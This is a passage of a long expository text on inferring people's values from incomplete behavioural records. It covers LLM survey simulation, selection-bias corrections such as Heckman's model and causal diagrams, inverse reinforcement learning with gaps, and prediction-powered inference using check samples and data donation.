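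Asking for a single answer can produce this exaggeration even when the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose one group makes up 70% of a population, and a policy is supported by 55% of that group and 45% of everyone else, so true support is 52%. A model that always gives a group's most common answer will put everyone in the first group in favour and everyone else against, which makes the weighted estimate 70%. Asking for probabilities should avoid this, but when Chen and colleagues did so, they still found significant exaggeration in most of their comparisons.

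*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) describes a related loss of minority opinions within simulated groups and attributes it to training that rewards accurate prediction. In *SimBench*, models did worse when answering for a specific group, especially one defined by religious practice, but Hu and colleagues had chosen the questions because groups differ on them. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with an American election study and also found that the models did poorly on subgroups and were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

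Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports a more favourable result. Researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University compared one commercial system with seven online sampling services, using 7,755 British participants, and found that the system's answers closely matched the human ones. Some of those services were opt-in panels, though, so a system that matches them may share their errors.

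Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen data. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on survey answers markedly improved predictions of how groups would respond, even for groups and topics that were not in the training data. The improvement comes from answers that pollsters collected by questioning people, so it does not show that a learner could make the same correction from posts and logs.

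### How answers hang together

Suppose half of a town wants lower taxes and half wants better public services. The same people may want both, or each half may want only one. A model that gets both percentages right could still be wrong about which is the case, and so about whether people would accept higher taxes to pay for services.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce such connections. It compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer like members of ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives. The first described the group in the prompt. The second used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit forums where members of a given group answer questions. Each version answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

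On single questions, OpinionGPT came closer to the real answers than prompting did for eight of the ten groups. Prompting often reduced a group's answers to one stereotyped reply, while OpinionGPT often overstated the disagreement within a group.

To study the connections, Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers to every question that had a numerical scale. They then calculated whether groups that scored high on one question also scored high on another, for each pair of questions. This gave one table of correlations for the real answers and one for each method. The figures below show how well each method's table matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match.

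| Answers compared with the real ones | Single questions | Broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Group described in the prompt | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Real answers, shuffled between groups | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One random half of the real sample against the other | 1.00 | 1.00 |

OpinionGPT was better than prompting on single questions but worse at reproducing this pattern, and neither method came close to it. OpinionGPT was slightly more accurate on the size of the correlations between single questions.

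These correlations are between group averages, which are only part of what connects people's answers. For any two questions,

total covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance between group averages

The model answered each question separately, with no memory of its other answers, so the first term is zero by design in the simulated data. Two conservatives who differ on taxes may also differ on religion in a predictable way, but this test could not detect that. The test also used only one small model and ten overlapping groups.

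In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models answer questionnaires on work and organisational change as those employees. The overall score combined six properties, including the spread of answers and the correlations between them. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical method that used no language model and copied the distributions and correlations in other employees' answers scored 0.82. The real answers of the same people scored 0.89.

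The simulated employees were too consistent. Their answers varied by 0.79 points on average within a questionnaire, compared with 1.19 for real people, and a simple classifier could almost always tell the two apart. In this study, though, changing the job role or education in a profile shifted the answers by roughly as much as real groups differed, so simulations do not always exaggerate group differences. The questionnaires covered attitudes to work, so the results may not carry over to moral or religious values.

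### What the tests leave open

When a model's answers differ from a group's, the cause could be the training text, the later training or the prompt. Older people may have written little of the text, and InstructGPT had almost no older raters. A prompt asking for "an old person's view" may also produce a stereotype that a fuller description would avoid. Any or all of these could explain why a model scores low on matching older people's answers.

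Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models why a doctor had reported a colleague for billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. Four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, attributed the report more to concern for others and less to a wish to harm the colleague than human participants did. A learner that relied on such a model to explain people's behaviour would attribute too little of it to malice.

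Claude's internal workings are not public, so Wu and Shi examined Gemma 4, an open Google model that showed the same tendency. They trained simple classifiers to detect each motive in the model's internal activity and put the results on the same scale as its ratings. For self-interest and the wish to do harm, the internal signal was about as low as the ratings, so the model was not detecting malice and then leaving it out of its answer. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal signal. The method shows where the gap appears as the model produces an answer, but it can't show whether malice was scarce in the text or later training weakened the signal.

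A good match with poll results is also ambiguous, because the training text can include reports of those results from newspapers and research institutes. A model trained on a report that 60% of Americans favour a policy can repeat the figure without inferring anything from how Americans behave. Chen and colleagues used recent survey waves partly to reduce this risk.

Surveys are also an imperfect measure of values. Santurkar and colleagues note that Pew's panel has had problems with people giving socially acceptable answers, and a model that matched the panel perfectly would reproduce those answers. In *SimBench*, models were better at predicting stated opinions than at predicting choices between gambles or choices in moral dilemmas, and even those choices were hypothetical. Someone who tells Pew that family comes first may still spend every weekend at the office, so a model that correctly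 predicts their survey answer could still be wrong about how they spend their time.

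## Modelling how behaviour comes to be recorded

An analyst who suspects that people's values affect whether they are recorded can model both what people value and how their behaviour enters the record, fitting the two parts to the data together. By contrast, weighting corrects a record only for measured traits, and a language model trained on the record adds no information about the people missing from it.

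Even with only two unknowns, this is hard. Let h be the share of a population who hold some value, and let r be the rate at which these holders enter the record, divided by the rate for everyone else. The share of holders in the record is then

recorded share = h·r / (h·r + 1 − h)

Suppose this share is 30%. The formula gives this result if 30% of the population hold the value and everyone is equally likely to enter the record (h = 0.3, r = 1). It also gives 30% if 60% hold the value but enter the record at two sevenths of the rate of other people (h = 0.6, r = 2/7). Every h between 0 and 1 fits equally well with some r, so a program that searches for the best pair will find a curve of them. A larger record would locate the curve more precisely but would not show which point on it is correct. To choose a point, the analyst needs an assumption or a fact from outside the record.

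### Heckman's two equations

Economists faced this problem when they studied women's wages. They could see what working women earned but not what women at home would have earned, and women with poor job offers were more likely to stay at home. In the 1970s James Heckman proposed jointly modelling the wage and the decision to work.

His model carries over to records of behaviour. Let y be how much someone cares about privacy, scored from their public posts:

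y = b·x + u

A person enters the record if g·z + e > 0

Here x stands for measured traits that affect the value, z for measured traits that affect recording, and b and g for the strength of these effects. The terms u and e stand for unmeasured influences on the value and on recording, respectively. Heckman assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations σ and 1 and correlation ρ. If ρ is negative, people who care more about privacy than their measured traits suggest are also less likely to enter the record, so the data are missing not at random.

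Under these assumptions, the average among recorded people is

average recorded y = b·x + ρσ · λ(g·z)

The correction term λ is the height of the standard bell curve at g·z divided by the area under the curve to the left of that point, which is the share of people with the same z who enter the record. λ is 0.29 when 84% of a group is recorded, 0.80 when half is and 1.53 when 16% is. The analyst first estimates g by comparing people inside and outside the record, and uses it to calculate λ for each recorded person. The analyst then regresses y on x and λ to estimate b and ρσ together. If the estimate of ρσ is close to zero, the analyst has found no sign of selection on unmeasured traits.

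The comparison needs some data on people outside the record. A platform could use its list of accounts, including those that have not posted, but someone who has only the downloaded posts cannot estimate g.

The method also needs a variable that affects whether behaviour is recorded but not the value itself. Suppose age is the only measured trait, and a learner can read the posts of 16% of young people, 50% of middle-aged people and 84% of old people. If ρσ is −6, selection lowers the three groups' average scores by 9.2, 4.8 and 1.7 points. The learner sees concern for privacy rise with age and must work out how much of the rise is real. The only evidence it can use is that selection puts the middle group 0.65 points above a straight line between the other two. If real concern rises with age in even a slight curve, the learner can't tell that curve from the effect of selection.

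### A change in default settings

A change in a platform's default privacy settings could provide what the ages do not. Suppose posts are public by default for accounts opened before March and private by default for later ones. A learner can read posts from 84% of the earlier accounts and 16% of the later ones. Among the accounts it can read, the average score for concern about privacy is 48.3 for the earlier group and 40.8 for the later group.

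If the two groups of users care equally about privacy on average, selection must explain the whole difference of 7.5 points. λ differs by 1.24 between the groups, so ρσ is about −6. Adding 6 × 0.29 to the earlier group's average gives an average of 50 for the whole population. The same kind of subtraction separated private value from approval when the club secretary varied how visible volunteering was.

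The default must affect only who gets recorded, and this assumption could easily fail. A platform might switch to private defaults after a scandal that made people worry about privacy. If the later users' true average were 53, their recorded average would be 43.8, and the learner would estimate ρσ at −3.6 and the overall average at 49.3, which is below the true average of either group. The new default might also attract cautious people who would otherwise have stayed away.

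Defaults can also change what people write. When accounts are private by default, the publicly readable ones belong to people who chose an audience, while many people whose accounts are public by default may never have thought about who reads their posts. The same person could therefore sound more guarded under one default than the other.

Even with a perfect default change, the learner can get a single number only by assuming a bell curve. Without that assumption, the learner is left with overlapping ranges, like those that Manski's bounds gave for the two shop branches.

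### Diagrams with a node for selection

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his colleagues studied what a learner can recover without assuming that data follow bell curves or that relationships are straight lines. In *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) used causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each cause to its effect, and added a node S for whether a person enters the data. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) worked out when a learner can use such a diagram to recover P(y | x), the share of people with trait x who have outcome y.

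They call P(y | x) recoverable if all populations that fit the diagram and produce the same selected data have the same P(y | x). They prove that the selected data alone are enough to recover P(y | x) if and only if S is independent of Y given X.

A diagram that works has arrows from age to both concern about privacy and S. Young people may post far more than old people, but among people of the same age, posting is unrelated to concern about privacy. Recorded 30-year-olds are therefore as likely to be concerned about privacy as 30-year-olds in general.

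Recovery fails if the arrows run from age to concern and from concern to S. The proof constructs two populations that produce the same record, as do the populations with 30% and 60% of holders. In one, half of the people hold the value, and holders enter the record with probability α and others with probability β. In the other, a share α/(α + β) hold it and everyone is equally likely to enter. No amount of data or analysis can distinguish the two without further assumptions.

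Comparisons between groups can be accurate even when the recorded shares are not. In the earlier population, 40% of the young and 80% of the old prize privacy. These shares correspond to odds of 2 to 3 and 4 to 1, so the odds are six times as high for the old. If people who prize privacy are half as likely as others to enter the record, the recorded shares are 25% and 67%. The odds fall to 1 to 3 and 2 to 1, but their ratio is still six. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, a learner would correctly infer that the utility of privacy is 1.8 units higher for the old than for the young, though it would be wrong about the level in both groups. The inferred difference is correct as long as prizing privacy reduces the chance of being recorded by the same factor at every age.

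Selection can also cause bias when it doesn't depend directly on either the trait or the value. Suppose people volunteer for a charity if they have spare time or strong convictions. Half the population has spare time and half has strong convictions, independently of each other, so two thirds of volunteers have strong convictions. If only people with spare time post online, just half of the volunteers who post have strong convictions, because the record misses the volunteers without spare time, all of whom have strong convictions.

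Outside data can make up for some of these gaps. Bareinboim and colleagues show that P(y | x) is recoverable if the analyst can find further traits C that make S independent of Y among people who share X and C, and also knows how common C is among people with trait X in the whole population:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S = 1) · P(c | x)

This is poststratification in different notation. The diagram adds a way to check which traits are sufficient, and C need not include every cause of selection. In one of their examples, an analyst who cannot measure one of the two direct causes can substitute another variable, but a different, larger set fails. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) builds on the same definition to develop a practical estimator.

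A learner still has to know which causal links to include in its model. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) examines ratings of language models' answers, which dissatisfied users are more likely to leave. Its core correction weights the ratings by topic, which assumes that, within a topic, users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers.

But people often click a thumbs-down because the answer annoyed them, which adds an arrow from dissatisfaction to feedback. Weighting by topic would then leave some of the bias in place, as weighting by age did when people who valued privacy were less likely to be recorded.

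Heckman's original problem also has an arrow from the outcome to S, because the wage affects whether someone works. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) concludes that nobody can correct for selection in this case without stronger assumptions about the shape of the relationships. Heckman's method therefore depends on its bell-curve assumption.

### Missing stretches of a route

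Behaviour is often recorded as a sequence, and part of the middle may be missing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) studied taxi routes with such gaps, which can occur when a vehicle loses its GPS signal. Learning only from the connected stretches is simple, but it discards the information about a taxi's route that comes from knowing the junctions where it disappeared and reappeared.

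To use this information, Mai and colleagues calculate the probability that a driver with a given reward function would get from the last recorded road link to the next one by any route. Suppose a driver at A goes to B with probability 0.7 and to C with probability 0.3. From B, half of the drivers continue to D, and from C, all of them do. The probability of reaching D is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, and this number takes the place of the missing steps in the likelihood. On a real road network there are too many routes to list, so the method solves a system of linear equations:

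π(s) = Σ P(s | s′) · π(s′)

Here π(s) is the chance of reaching link s, the sum runs over the links s′ that lead to it, and π is 1 at the starting link. The learner then adjusts the reward function to make the recorded parts of all routes as probable as possible.

The researchers tested this on 1,832 taxi routes through a network of 7,288 links, with a reward function based on features such as travel time, left turns and U-turns. They deleted a stretch from each route, kept the original for comparison and repeated the process ten times. The methods they tried performed about equally well when each link had less than a 40% chance of deletion. When the chance was higher, their method predicted the full routes better than learning from connected stretches alone. When the gaps were long, a rival method that filled them with a limited set of possible routes did worse than ignoring them.

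The researchers chose the length and position of the gaps at random, so the gaps were unrelated to why a driver took a particular road. But gaps can depend on the route when the driver turns off the tracker himself. Suppose he takes a detour past a betting shop on 20 of 100 trips and always switches the tracker off for it. The signal also fails on 8 of his 80 ordinary trips. The record has 72 complete trips, all by the main road, and 28 with gaps. A learner that treats the gaps as random will conclude that he always takes the main road. A learner that allows for deliberate gaps can only place the detour's share between 0% and 28%.

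The gaps in these routes are at least visible, because the taxi reappears somewhere else. If the driver leaves the tracker off for a whole trip, nothing in the learner's data will show that there was a trip. Benac and colleagues look for another less visible kind of gap, in the record of the circumstances that people knew about when they acted.

### Silence as a choice

A learner could treat a driver's choice to turn off the tracker as evidence about the driver's values. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general way to do this for people who interact with robots. The designer specifies the options a person had and translates each into something the robot can evaluate, usually a course of action the robot could take. The logistic rule then gives the probability of the person's choice under any reward function.

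Pressing a robot's off switch is a choice between stopping the robot where it is and letting it carry on. Doing nothing is one of the options, so a person who leaves the switch alone also provides evidence. Jeon and colleagues also discuss an untrodden carpet beside a paved path. If people have walked through the room to the same destination without marking the carpet, they probably avoided it on purpose, although the robot never saw them do so.

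How a person chooses to give feedback is also informative. In one simulation, a person watches a robot cross a grid with lava in it, and can either correct its path or switch it off. When every correction leads through lava, the person switches it off. A robot that considers the unused corrections becomes surer that lava is bad than one that considers only the off switch. When the person corrects the path instead, the robot learns that reaching the goal matters enough to keep going.

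The same reasoning would make the decision to post or stay silent part of the evidence. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and 120 post in favour of a plan, 80 post against it and 800 say nothing. The posts alone suggest 60% support. A joint model has to explain the silence as well:

| Supporters who post | Opponents who post | Support among all members |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 15% | 40% | 80% |
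| 60% | 10% | 20% |

All three rows produce exactly 120 posts in favour and 80 against. Even with a count of the silent members, the model also needs an estimate of how likely each side is to post. That estimate could come from an assumption about how posting depends on the strength of people's opinions, what they give up by posting and what reaction they expect, but different assumptions lead to different rows.

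Members who never opened the discussion did not choose to stay silent. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may be wrong about which options a person had when these are unstated, and Freedman and colleagues' example of a shopper who never saw the cheap peanuts shows how badly that can turn out. Jeon and colleagues also simulated a robot that misjudges how deliberately people choose their form of feedback. When the person chose at random but the robot assumed a deliberate choice, the robot's beliefs were far off and its plans did much worse. When the person chose at least moderately carefully, misjudging how carefully did little damage to the robot's beliefs. They conclude that the robot should stop assuming deliberate choice when people seem to choose poorly.

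Jeon and colleagues designed this for people trying to communicate with a robot. Most people deciding whether to post are thinking about friends and strangers, so a decision not to post is evidence about what they expect from those readers as well as what they value.

### Separating wants from mistakes

All these models need a rule that turns values into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this rule cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They call the rule a planner, which is whatever in a person turns a reward function into actions, including biases and mistakes.

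Suppose a woman checks her phone at two o'clock every morning. She may enjoy it and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to sleep and be unable to stop herself. Her behaviour is also consistent with her wanting nothing and having a planner that produces phone-checking regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

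Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together. The planner that ignores rewards is about as simple as any explanation can be. A reward function that gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else is just as simple when combined with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person who pursues their goals well from one who has the opposite goals and always pursues them as badly as possible.

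Program length depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express operations such as "reverse this" briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most of us would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. The accepted explanation would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, and people from different cultures disagree about what counts as a bias, as do individuals with their own earlier judgements.

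This limit is separate from sampling bias. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, which is in effect a complete record, so even a perfect correction for selection would not solve the problem. A learner that models recording has this problem twice, because it needs one planner to interpret what people posted and another to interpret why others did not post. A silent forum member may prefer silence, or may have meant to write for weeks and never got round to it.

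### What watching and intervening can settle

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower version of the question, with one kind of mistake. Its simulated user chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. At each choice, the user draws one plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

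A biased user misperceives some results. In the simplest version, they see a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, whatever they believed beforehand. An option with a true success rate of μ then appears to have a success rate of

ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ)

Suppose one café serves a good meal 40% of the time and another 80% of the time, and a customer remembers half of the bad meals as good (u = 1, v = 0.5). To this customer, the cafés seem to serve good meals 70% and 90% of the time. A customer with an accurate memory, in a town where the cafés do serve good meals at those rates, has the same experiences. If both customers start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, their choices follow the same probabilities, however long the observer watches.

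Biechy and colleagues prove this for any number of options with yes-or-no results. An observer who initially puts the chance of bias at 30% will still put it at 30% after seeing a million choices. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, machine-learning classifiers used to identify the biased users were right 50% of the time.

For some purposes, this ambiguity matters little. Rewriting the formula as ν = v + (u − v)·μ shows that the better café also seems better to the biased customer as long as u is larger than v. An observer could therefore misjudge how good the cafés are and still identify which one serves the customer better. The order reverses only if the customer takes failures for successes more often than they recognise real successes.

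The observer's difficulty also comes partly from the record leaving out the results of the choices. In the simulations, an observer who saw those results could distinguish the two kinds of user. A learner with independent ratings of the cafés' meals would be in a similar position.

Confirmation bias does more damage. In the second version of the model, the more a user expects an option to succeed, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Under certain starting beliefs, such a user can settle permanently on a worse option, and a log of their choices would then look like a steady preference for it. In one simulation with four options, the loss by round 1,000, compared with always choosing the best option, was 17 times as large for biased users as for unbiased users.

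An observer who can intervene may detect confirmation bias by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. If the user is confident enough at the start, this test separates the two types to any desired accuracy within a number of rounds the observer can calculate in advance. The calculation gave 260 rounds for one case, but the simulated users were already 90% separable after 16.

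| Kind of bias | Watching choices | Making an option fail repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| The same misperception whatever the user believes | Cannot reveal it | Cannot reveal it if the user recognises every failure; otherwise open |
| Confirmation bias | Open question | Can reveal it if the user starts out confident enough |

The results apply to users who fit the model. Biechy and colleagues tested them on simulated users and language models, not on people. They acknowledge that 16 forced failures in a row would frustrate real users and could drive them away. They also call for a strict ban on fabricated results, and say that safe tests need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that users can verify. A learner that only observes could not run the test. It could look for accidental failures, such as a week when a delivery service kept losing parcels, and see which customers stayed. It would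 need to know about the lost parcels and about any other reason the customers had to stay.

### Useful answers from partial knowledge

None of these results prevents a learner from drawing limited conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann say their own result is "no reason for despair", because a few modest assumptions about people might allow a learner to infer the rest from enough data. An analyst can also run a what-if analysis like the one for the posted quarrels, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. For a record in which 30% show some value, the calculation is short:

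| Rate at which holders enter the record, relative to others | Share of the population who hold the value |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 10% |
| 2 times | 18% |
| Equal | 30% |
| Half | 46% |
| Three sevenths | 50% |
| Two sevenths | 60% |
| One tenth | 81% |

People who hold the value are a minority unless they enter the record at less than three sevenths of the rate of others. An analyst who has good reason to think that the ratio of the two rates lies between a half and two can therefore conclude that most people do not hold the value. That is enough for a designer who needs only that fact, but not for someone who needs to know whether the share is nearer 20% or 40%.

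The range for the factor has to come from evidence about recording. A 10% fall, like the one in reading that Penney attributed to the surveillance disclosures, would matter little here, because correcting for it raises a 30% share only to 32%. The decision to post about a divorce or a lost faith could easily involve much larger factors. If an analyst is 95% sure that the factor lies between a quarter and four, the 95% range for the share runs from 10% to 63%.

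Assumptions about planners vary just as much in how safe they are. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that people don't always pursue the opposite of what they want, and this rules out the strangest of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations. It is much harder to say how often someone scrolling at two in the morning is doing what they want, so a sensitivity analysis has to vary that too. This uncertainty can add to the uncertainty about whose behaviour is recorded, because the people who scroll most may also have the most entries in the record.

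Researchers can at least measure the recording factor. If they surveyed a random sample of the population, including people who never post, and found that 60% held the value, the 30% in the record would imply a factor of two sevenths.

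## Checking the record against a representative sample

A survey of this kind is a check sample. Researchers draw it from the target population with known selection probabilities and use it to measure the error in the record. A learner that uses a check sample relies on more than found records, but it still doesn't need to act. Researchers can choose the people, ask the questions and add the answers to the history before the learner starts, so Hibbard's safety proof still holds. If the learner chose the questions itself, it would no longer be only an observer.

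### Adding the average error

Researchers could average the answers in the check sample and ignore the record. The difference estimator, an old tool of survey statisticians, uses both. A model predicts each person's value from their traces. The learner averages these predictions over the whole population, then adds the model's average error in the check sample:

estimate = mean of f over the population + mean of (y − f) over the check sample

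Here f is the prediction for a person and y is the measured value, for instance 1 for someone who says they prize privacy and 0 for someone who doesn't.

Suppose a country has 900,000 adults, and 60% of them prize privacy. Half of the adults left traces. For 300,000 people, the traces suggest a concern for privacy, and the model predicts a 0.7 probability that each of them prizes it. The model predicts 0.1 for each of the other 600,000, including the 450,000 who left no traces. The average prediction is 0.30, half the true figure. In reality, 90% of the first group and 45% of the second prize privacy.

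Researchers now question 1,000 adults drawn at random from the population register. By chance, 360 come from the first group, and 324 of them prize privacy. Of the 640 from the second group, 288 do. In total, 61.2% of the sample prize privacy. The model's average prediction for these 1,000 people is 0.316, so its predictions are too low by 0.296 on average. Adding this to 0.30 gives an estimate of 59.6%.

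The sample's own figure was too high because the sample contained 360 people from the first group, while an average sample would have 333. The estimator uses the predictions to correct for this imbalance.

When the learner has a prediction for everyone in the population, the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of y − f in the check sample and n is the sample's size. Here s is 0.443 and n is 1,000, so the standard error is 1.40 percentage points. Using the answers alone, the standard deviation is 0.487 and the standard error is 1.54 points. With the predictions, 1,000 interviews are as informative as about 1,210 without them.

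The 1,000 answers in the check sample moved the estimate from 30% to about 60%, while the 900,000 predictions changed the sample's own figure by only 1.6 points.

A prediction of 0.1 may be a poor guess for someone with no traces, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because the check sample includes such people and its average error accounts for them. The estimate would be biased if the population's average prediction left them out. For example, the average prediction among the 450,000 adults with traces is 0.50, and a learner that added the sample's average error to that figure would get 79.6%.

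If some people were more likely than others to enter the check sample, the learner divides each person's error by their probability of selection, as Horvitz and Thompson did with recorded values. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives this version and notes that it is unbiased however poor the predictions are.

### Prediction-powered inference

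Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this kind of correction into a general method for machine learning. The method combines a small set of measured outcomes with a large set of predictions. It gives valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients without assuming anything about the model that made the predictions. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that, for an average, the formula is identical to the difference estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976.

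Bad predictions can make the original method less precise than the sample alone. In the privacy example, if the model had assigned its predictions of 0.7 and 0.1 at random, the variance of y − f would be 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the answers themselves, and 1,000 interviews with predictions would be only as precise as 750 without them. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the predictions by a number λ, chosen from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. With random predictions, the best λ is zero, so the predictions have no effect. With the model's actual predictions, the best λ is 0.75, the ratio of the real difference between the two groups (45 points) to the predicted difference (60 points). The 1,000 interviews are then as precise as about 1,230 without predictions.

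With the best λ and a very large set of predictions, n interviews are worth about

n / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. It is 0.19 in the example.

A learner also needs a model to make the predictions. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to train one on the check sample itself. The analyst splits the sample into parts and predicts the answers in each part with a model trained on the others. If the model instead predicted answers it was trained on, it could have memorised them, and its errors in the check sample would look much smaller than those elsewhere.

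Mozer shows that applying a single correction to everyone can bias comparisons between groups. Suppose a model's predictions are 10 points too low for the young and 50 points too low for the old, and the two groups are equally large. Adding the average error of 30 points to both makes the figure for the young 20 points too high and the figure for the old 20 points too low. The difference between them is wrong by 40 points, however large the check sample is. A separate correction for each group avoids this bias but is less precise. With the same spread of errors as in the privacy example, a group with 40 people in the check sample would have a standard error of 7 points.

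Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured the gain in precision for 83 questions from two American surveys, one on health and one on opinions. Their large file was a government survey of more than 3 million people, and their models predicted answers from traits such as age, education and occupation. On average, the best type of model improved precision as much as 12% more interviews would have for the health survey and 7.5% more for the opinion survey. The gain was over 20% for a few items, including views on legalising marijuana, but the models predicted many social and political attitudes poorly. Language models added less than 3% on average, though they can help with questions that nobody has answered before. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a model trained on 1,000 answers.

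### How well traces predict values

In *Predicting demographics, moral foundations, and human values from digital behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2019) tested whether what people do online reveals more about their values than their age and occupation do. They studied 7,633 Americans, whom they describe as closely representative of the population. Participants filled in questionnaires and were paid to let the researchers log either their desktop browsing or their phone use for a month. The logs listed the websites participants visited but not the individual pages, and the phone logs also listed apps.

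One questionnaire measured five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Another measured the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Kalimeri and colleagues divided people into high and low scorers on each scale and trained a model to distinguish the two groups using their logs. The table shows the best result for each trait, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For a trait with two classes, the result is the probability that the model ranks a random high scorer above a random low scorer.

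| Trait | Best score |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 |
| Ethnicity | 0.74 |
| Age group | 0.71 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.70 |
| Income | 0.60 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Five moral foundations | 0.58 (fairness) to 0.67 (purity) |
| Ten basic values | 0.56 (benevolence) to 0.62 (universalism) |

These scores imply small gains for a check sample. If the model's ratings of high and low scorers follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.56 corresponds to an R² of about 0.01, and a score of 0.67 to about 0.09. With the logs, 1,000 interviews would then be as informative as 1,010 to 1,050 for the basic values, and as at most about 1,100 for the moral foundations. For gender, they would be as informative as 1,800, but the share of women is already known without a survey.

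A learner could still use the logs to guess people's gender and age and then weight the record by those guesses. But demographic weights left most of the error in Pew's opt-in polls. Education, one of the traits that distorted the large vaccination surveys, was also hard to predict from the logs.

The questionnaires may be part of the difficulty. Answers to the items meant to measure power or tradition were not very consistent, which suggests the scores were too noisy for any model to predict well. A fuller record that included the text of people's messages might predict values better than a list of websites. However, Kalimeri and colleagues note that in 2014 Chen, Hsieh and colleagues predicted broad groups of values about as well from the words people used on social media.

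The sample was also less representative than the description suggests. Hispanic people made up 4.5% of it, compared with 17.8% of the population, and people aged 18 to 24 made up 3.4%, compared with 13.0%. The share with at least a bachelor's degree is 28% in one table, close to the census figure, but another table lists 63% as college graduates or postgraduates. Everyone in the study had agreed to a month of monitoring, so it had no data on people who would refuse.

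### Asking people for their logs

To calculate a model's error for someone in the check sample, researchers need both the person's answers and their traces. They can get the traces through data donation, in which they ask survey members to download a copy of the data that a company holds about them and pass it on. European law entitles people to this copy.

Few do. Mulder (2026), in *From Surveys to Digital Traces*, describes a request for data on WhatsApp groups in LISS, a Dutch panel whose organisers recruit members at random from the population register. Of 4,800 people in the sample, 75% took part in the survey, 19% agreed to donate and 10% actually did. In *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* (Keusch, 2025), 29% of 2,086 panel members aged 50 and over were willing to donate exercise data from their phones, and 12% succeeded. (About a third of Pew's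 TikTok users gave a working username, but that takes far less effort.)

The WhatsApp study had 3,598 survey respondents but only 492 donors, which may be too few to make the traces worth using. To estimate how common a value is as precisely as the 3,598 answers would, an analyst who calculated the average error from the donors alone would need predictions with an R² above 0.86. No result from Kalimeri and colleagues is close to that.

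Donors also differ from other people. In Keusch's study, the share in paid work was 23 percentage points higher among donors than among all respondents. The shares with high education and with high trust in government and research were both 17 points higher, and the share with the most health-related limitations was 11 points lower. The data were meant to measure exercise, so refusal was connected with what the researchers were studying.

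Keusch's refusers most often expected technical difficulties (27%), followed by privacy concerns (21%) and doubts about the usefulness of the research (20%). *The blind spot in data donations* (2024), another Dutch study, found that donation depended on age and digital skills but not on privacy concerns or trust. If skill is the main obstacle, simpler tools could bring in many of the missing people. For example, a company that already holds the logs could match them to consenting respondents itself, so that respondents don't have to download them. If privacy concern is the main obstacle, simpler tools won't help, and a check sample that counts only donors will underestimate that concern.

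*How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which Ernesto de León compared data donors with a Dutch probability sample. Of about 4,600 people invited, 500 donated. They differed from the full sample in personality, ideology, trust in science and digital skills. The relationships between these traits and online behaviour were often similar, though some changed direction. De León concluded that donated data are more defensible than critics had assumed. Training a prediction model depends on such relationships, so their similarity is encouraging. But the difference estimator also requires the right average error, which similar relationships do not guarantee.

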